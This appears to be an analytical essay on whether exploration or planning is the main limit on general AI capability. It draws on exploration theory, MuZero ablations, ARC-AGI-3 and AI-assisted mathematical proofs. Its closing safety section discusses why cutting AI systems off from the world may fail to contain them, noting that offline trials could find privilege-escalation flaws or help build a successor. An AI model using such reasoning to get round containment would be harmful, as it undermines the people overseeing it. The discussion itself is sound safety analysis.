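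A player can also reset a level at any time and undo moves in some games, so an error uses up actions but never permanently ends the attempt. An agent can therefore touch an unknown object just to see what happens, which would be reckless in an environment with traps.

ARC-AGI-3 is closed-ended. Every level has a solution that ordinary people found in a short session, and the levels come in a helpful order. Zeng and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, with and without Schema, in MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 hidden gems. After 10,000 actions, both agents had visited 95 rooms. Over the next 10,000, the agent with Schema found 38 more rooms and the agent without it found 18. After 36 hours and 27,819 actions, the agent with Schema had collected 33 gems, slightly more than the median of 29 among the 50 best human players, but had not entered 117 of the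 rooms.

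## Is exploration rather than planning the limit on general capability?

A failed attempt in ARC-AGI-3 costs an agent only some moves, but outside games experience is often much harder to get. Several researchers argue that it has become the main thing AI systems lack, and that better planning can't make up for it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can't plan its way to good decisions without the right experience.
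2. Given the right data, present methods learn well.
3. Data from people covers only what people have already explored.
4. Further progress in general capability therefore depends on exploration.

### Three versions of the argument

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, make the most complete case that exploration limits general capability. They argue that the bottleneck has moved from training models to finding useful data for them. A model trained on a fixed dataset goes out of date, and an agent in a fixed simulator can learn only what its designers built into it. They call one model more general than another if it performs adequately on more tasks and does at least as well on every task where the other is adequate. They conclude that, under this definition, a system keeps becoming more general if and only if it explores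 without limit, which includes finding or inventing new environments.

They give the example of a virtual assistant that learns to shop online. It finds good deals on Amazon, visits Amazon more often, gets better at using it and eventually never looks anywhere else. Retraining the assistant on its own experience only reinforces the habit, because nearly all of that experience comes from Amazon.

In *The Era of Exploration*, Yiding Jiang (2025) describes pretraining as an "exploration tax" because it takes resources up front to make a model's later attempts at a problem mostly sensible. He divides the remaining exploration into choosing which problems to learn from and choosing which attempts to make at each one. An agent learns tricks that don't transfer if it has too few problems, and it learns little from any problem if it makes too few good attempts. He expects experts to design many of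 the problems in their own fields.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that relying on experts is the bottleneck. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent can never finish learning. Javed's example is a drone that navigates by echolocation. To produce artificial training data for it, someone would first have to understand how such a drone should fly, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake". Neither dismisses planning, and Javed wants agents to plan with simulators that they build and correct themselves.

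Exploration does not have the same meaning in all these versions. For Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, it includes collecting song lyrics from the web because a model has learned too few. If almost any search for new data counts as exploration, the conclusion is hard to deny but gives little guidance on how agents should act. It gives much more if exploration means acting to gain experience the agent lacks.

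### Exploring first and planning afterward

AIXI's failures show that unlimited planning can't make up for an agent's having stopped exploring. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) separates exploration from planning completely. The agent first explores an environment that gives no rewards. It then loses access to the environment, receives a reward function that an adversary may have chosen, and has to compute a nearly optimal policy from the data it recorded.

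To explore, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in a particular state at a particular step of an episode, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there. It does this for every state and step, then runs the policies in random order and records what happens. From the records it estimates how likely each action is to lead to each state, and any standard planner can then use these estimates to find a policy.

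Suppose the environment has $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode, and the final policy may fall short of the best by $\varepsilon$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of episodes an agent needs is about

$$\frac{SAH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{if it knows the reward in advance, and at least}\ \ \frac{S^2AH^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{if it doesn't.}$$

With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, that is 160,000 episodes with a known reward and 16 million without one. The 16 million episodes would prepare the agent for every possible reward function, so beyond about 100 unrelated tasks, exploring once would take fewer episodes than learning each task separately. The guarantee for Jin and colleagues' own algorithm grows as $H^5$ instead of $H^2$, so with that algorithm it could take many more tasks to reach that point. The agent can also ignore states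 that are almost impossible to reach, which in this example means any state that no policy reaches more than once in 40,000 episodes.

The theorem makes the first premise precise. An agent that has explored enough can plan for any goal without further experience, while no planner can fill in missing records. But the theorem measures only the number of episodes and ignores the amount of computation, so it can't show that exploration is the harder problem. In chess, the rules provide a complete model of the game, so the whole difficulty lies in planning.

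*Look Before You Leap* (2026) applies a similar test to language models. Each model explored text-based environments without a task, and a second, fixed agent then tried to complete tasks there. The models explored poorly. Reinforcement learning on specific tasks could make them explore less effectively, and bad exploration could leave the second agent worse off than no exploration. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) also found that insufficient exploration limited agents' knowledge of their surroundings more than failures to retrieve stored information did. Both results may reflect incentives more than ability, since developers usually train agents to finish a task in as few steps as possible, which discourages exploration.

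### What planning did for MuZero

An older experiment measured the value of planning by removing it. MuZero, a DeepMind agent, learns a model of a game and uses it to search through possible futures. During training, the search helps to choose moves and also produces the targets that the agent's neural network learns to match. After training, it helps to choose moves in the final test. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, switched these uses on and off across eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, a box-pushing puzzle and Go on a small board. They scored a network with random weights as 0% and the full agent as 100%:

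| Where the agent used its full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (it looked only one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Choosing moves in training | 66.7% |
| Producing learning targets | 68.5% |
| Both | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing moves in the final test | 100% |

Planning was therefore most useful while the agent was still learning. It chose better moves in training, which gave the agent better experience. It also produced better learning targets, which improved credit assignment because the search compared what different actions would lead to. Much of the benefit of planning came through exploration and credit assignment, the two abilities that the argument contrasts with it.

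Planning added less once training was over. In the final test, search helped a lot only in Go and Acrobot, the task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator and let the agent run up to 625 simulations per move, the median score rose by only about 2 points. In a simplified version of Pac-Man, search with the simulator helped agents in unfamiliar mazes, but they still did much worse than agents trained on those mazes.

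The failure of one search method helps to explain why. It tried every action equally and performed terribly, even with a perfect simulator. The agent had learned to judge situations mainly from the moves it usually made, so its estimates for other moves were unreliable, and the search kept choosing moves that only looked good. This strongly supports the first premise, because the agent had an accurate model and plenty of computation but lacked experience of the moves it was considering.

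The tasks may have made planning look less important than it is. Hamrick and colleagues suspected that many of the tasks didn't require sophisticated reasoning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also presents evidence that a model-free agent with no built-in search had learned to search inside its own network. In a box-pushing puzzle, the agent worked backward from a box at the end of a corridor, and it searched more thoroughly when it had extra time before moving. Switching off an explicit search may therefore leave some planning in place.

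Search at the moment of action also helps some recent robots more. In *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026), a robot's average success rate across 18 kitchen tasks rose from 66% to 80% when it considered 16 candidates before acting instead of 1. The rate rose from 20% to 63% for setting up a coffee mug but stayed at 87% for opening a single door.

### Learning well from the right data

The second premise is weaker. Jiang and colleagues concede that current methods may not capture causal understanding, robust symbolic reasoning or planning at several levels of detail. They maintain that data would still be a limit even if researchers solved all of these problems. That may be true, but it doesn't show that data is the tightest limit today.

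In *Position*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested language models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that their reasoning transferred poorly from familiar material. They attribute this to models learning reasoning and knowledge together, and propose teaching reasoning separately, by reinforcement learning on artificial tasks. Newer models have weakened this objection. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules very well, at least within a single session and with its reasoning preserved.

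Sutton's complaint is instead that a language model's weights never change while people use it. The model can write notes, but as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, an agent that relies on notes can lose much of what it has found, and gathering more experience is a wasteful way to fix this.

Sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given amount of experience, raises a similar problem. Agent57, for example, needed decades of play per Atari game. If an algorithm needs a million attempts but only 100,000 are feasible, its designers can try to run ten times as many or make the algorithm learn ten times as much from each. They can't tell from the shortage alone which will be easier, although GRPO, for one, leaves much of what an agent sees unused.

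Some evidence suggests that better exploration can make up for weak learning. Yiding Jiang and his co-authors tested agents on Procgen, a set of games with automatically generated levels. Pairing an existing algorithm with a stronger exploration strategy doubled its performance on levels it had never seen, without any of the usual techniques against overfitting. Jiang admits there have been few successes of this kind with language models. Tuyls and colleagues found that their own novelty bonus worked fairly well with language models. But they wrote in October 2025 that it was unclear which exploration methods from game-playing agents, if any, would scale to modern ones.

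### What people have found but not worked out

The third premise is true, but people haven't worked out all the consequences of what they have found. For example, Anthropic described in August 2026 how a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is about the points where a certain function equals zero, and it says that all the ones that matter for prime numbers lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them.

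Claude's first 650 ideas failed. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half. They wrote hundreds of programs, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis in that attempt, but it raised the bound from 41.6% to 67.2% by combining recent papers by several mathematicians with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000.

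Everything needed was already in print, so the missing step was reasoning. This weakens the argument considerably for mathematics, where a great deal may still follow from published work, but much less for questions about facts that nobody has recorded. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton gives the example of what his interviewers were thinking at that moment. This mattered to him because he was talking to them about investment, and he could not have learned it by reading.

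### Thinking instead of trying

Longer reasoning has been one of the most efficient ways to improve a model's answers using what it already knows. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares it with further reinforcement learning, using charts OpenAI published for its early reasoning models. On AIME problems, 100 times as much computation at run time raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take roughly 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

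Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that extra reasoning is often the more efficient choice on tasks a model can already solve. But it cautions that the factor of 10,000 rests on a few points from charts whose horizontal axes originally had no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the returns to training. In one comparison at much smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Reinforcement learning also lets models complete some tasks that they could not have solved before with any amount of extra reasoning.

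Extra reasoning at run time needs no new experience, so these gains count in favor of planning. However, as Ord points out, models learned to use such long reasoning through reinforcement learning. Poor returns on training computation also don't show that exploration brings poor returns. Most of that computation goes to attempts the model samples in the ordinary way, so the comparison is weak evidence about what better-chosen attempts would achieve.

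Ord's other worry was that users pay for long reasoning every time they run a model. That cost is falling quickly. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and Genewein and colleagues cite a later estimate of a factor of 13.

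An agent can also use its reasoning to decide what to try. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), a model first describes a strategy in words and then acts on it. This can produce attempts with different aims, whereas random sampling often changes only the wording. Agents trained this way learned tasks that the original model had failed even after many attempts.

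In such cases exploration becomes a form of planning, as it is for AIXI, although planning can't supply the result of an experiment. Even Jin and colleagues' agent has to find a route to each state before it can explore there. Yang and colleagues count tree search among the exploration methods for language models, while Hamrick and colleagues study it as planning.

### Proofs with a tireless checker

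Mathematics is the field where thinking has gone furthest toward replacing experience. Much of the recent progress relies on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The agent in *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A much simpler agent that only alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean solved the same nine, but cost more on the hardest ones.

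In September 2026, OpenAI used the same combination of reasoning and checking on a far larger scale. About 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and proved that a solution can break down, with the speed becoming infinite at a point. Another model translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours. The computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The agents relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed over several years, so people had already done a crucial part of the exploring.

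Human guidance mattered even more for the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved with Claude in November. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which needed only one prompt.

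Strictly speaking, these are successes of planning. The rules of proof are completely known, so an agent with unlimited computation could list every possible proof until it found the right one. In practice, the agents learned a lot by trial and error, because they got information from each failed idea that would have been hard to compute in advance. They didn't need to wait for the outside world to respond to these trials.

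A solution that is quick to check may still be slow to find. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly, and researchers generally expect the answer to be no. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but that P versus NP itself was still open in early December. The agents succeeded both because pretraining and earlier mathematics had made good ideas likely enough to find and because Lean could reject the bad ones.

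### The price of a trial

How far this success will spread depends largely on what a trial costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Fields differ enormously in how quickly and definitely anyone can test an idea:

| Field | What a trial takes | What judges the result | Starting again |
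|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Computation | A proof checker | Always possible |
| Software | A run of the program | Tests, and later its users | Usually possible in a copy |
| Laboratory work | Equipment, materials and time | Measurements, often noisy | Possible with new materials |
| Institutions | People living under a new rule, often for years | Statistics and argument | Rarely possible |

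Software is close to mathematics in that tests can check much of the work. Genewein and colleagues list a project that moved a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks. But tests can miss errors, and they don't measure whether people will like the program.

In laboratory work, the time each experiment takes sets a harder limit. Genewein and colleagues also mention AI systems that use tournaments to compare hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. Such a tournament can improve the next experiment, but someone still has to run it. The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem finished in 88 hours. If each trial had been a cell culture that takes a week to grow, they wouldn't have had their first result by then, even with 10,000 cultures growing at once.

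Learning by trial is even harder with institutions. A city that tries a new housing law gets one result after several years, and it can't rerun those years under the old law for comparison. People also change their behavior in response to the law and to predictions about it. An agent advising the city can learn from other cities' records, but there are no records for a policy that no city has tried.

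Simulators can make trials faster, though they omit some details of the real world. According to Jiang and colleagues, a simulator can produce billions of samples in a few hours. When the interviewers at Sequoia Capital pointed to self-driving cars trained largely in simulation, Javed replied that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and fixing it. Real-world trials were therefore still necessary, and the engineers were doing them.

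Planning is more worthwhile when trials are expensive. Suppose an agent can spend $1 on reasoning before each trial for a 1% chance of success, or $10 for a 2% chance. If a trial costs one cent, as a simple computer check might, each success costs about $101 with less reasoning and $500 with more, so the agent should reason briefly and run more trials. If a trial costs $10,000, the extra reasoning halves the cost per success, from about $1,000,000 to $500,000.

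Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette's claim that a system becomes more general "if and only if" it explores seems too strong for the near future. Better memory or longer reasoning can let a model succeed at more tasks with no new training data, which makes it more general by their definition. Their claim is more plausible over the long run, because an agent that never gets new information will eventually have inferred all it can from what it has.

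### What follows for safety

If AI systems mainly lack experience, restricting their live interaction with the world might limit them more than keeping planning theory secret. This is an inference from the argument, but it is hard to dispute that little theory is left to withhold. AIXI's definition fits on one line, Jin and colleagues' exploration algorithm takes a dozen, and Hamrick and colleagues included pseudocode for MuZero's search. A developer can still refuse an agent access to the internet, a laboratory or a bank account, which would also keep it away from many mistakes that it couldn't undo.

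Pretraining is the main difficulty with limiting a model's capability by restricting its interaction with the world. Yiding Jiang argues that pretraining supplies in advance the results of exploration that a model would otherwise have to do itself. If he is right, a model that never interacts with the world still inherits much of what people learned by doing so, and the restriction can't remove that knowledge. He also points out that a small model can inherit a larger one's advantage by training on its output, so one system's exploration can benefit others that have never explored. Restricting interaction should therefore matter most for abilities that require new experiments, and least for those that people have already described in detail.

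Isolation from the outside world should also matter little when an agent can run its own trials on a computer. Genewein and colleagues cite a system that found nearly a thousand ways for a user to gain unauthorized privileges on machines running the Linux kernel. Anyone can copy Linux and test it offline, so a system with no outside connection could do much of the same work. Yudkowsky considers AI research testable too. If he is right, an isolated system with enough computing power could help build a more capable successor, which might need less experience to learn the same things.

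A restriction on live access would also miss much of the experience that AI systems already generate. A language model's weights don't change while people use it, but its developers can record its conversations and tasks and train the next version on them. Jiang and colleagues list this as one of the two main ways to gather new training data. A rule meant to limit what AI systems learn from the world would have to cover these records as well as what a system can access during training.
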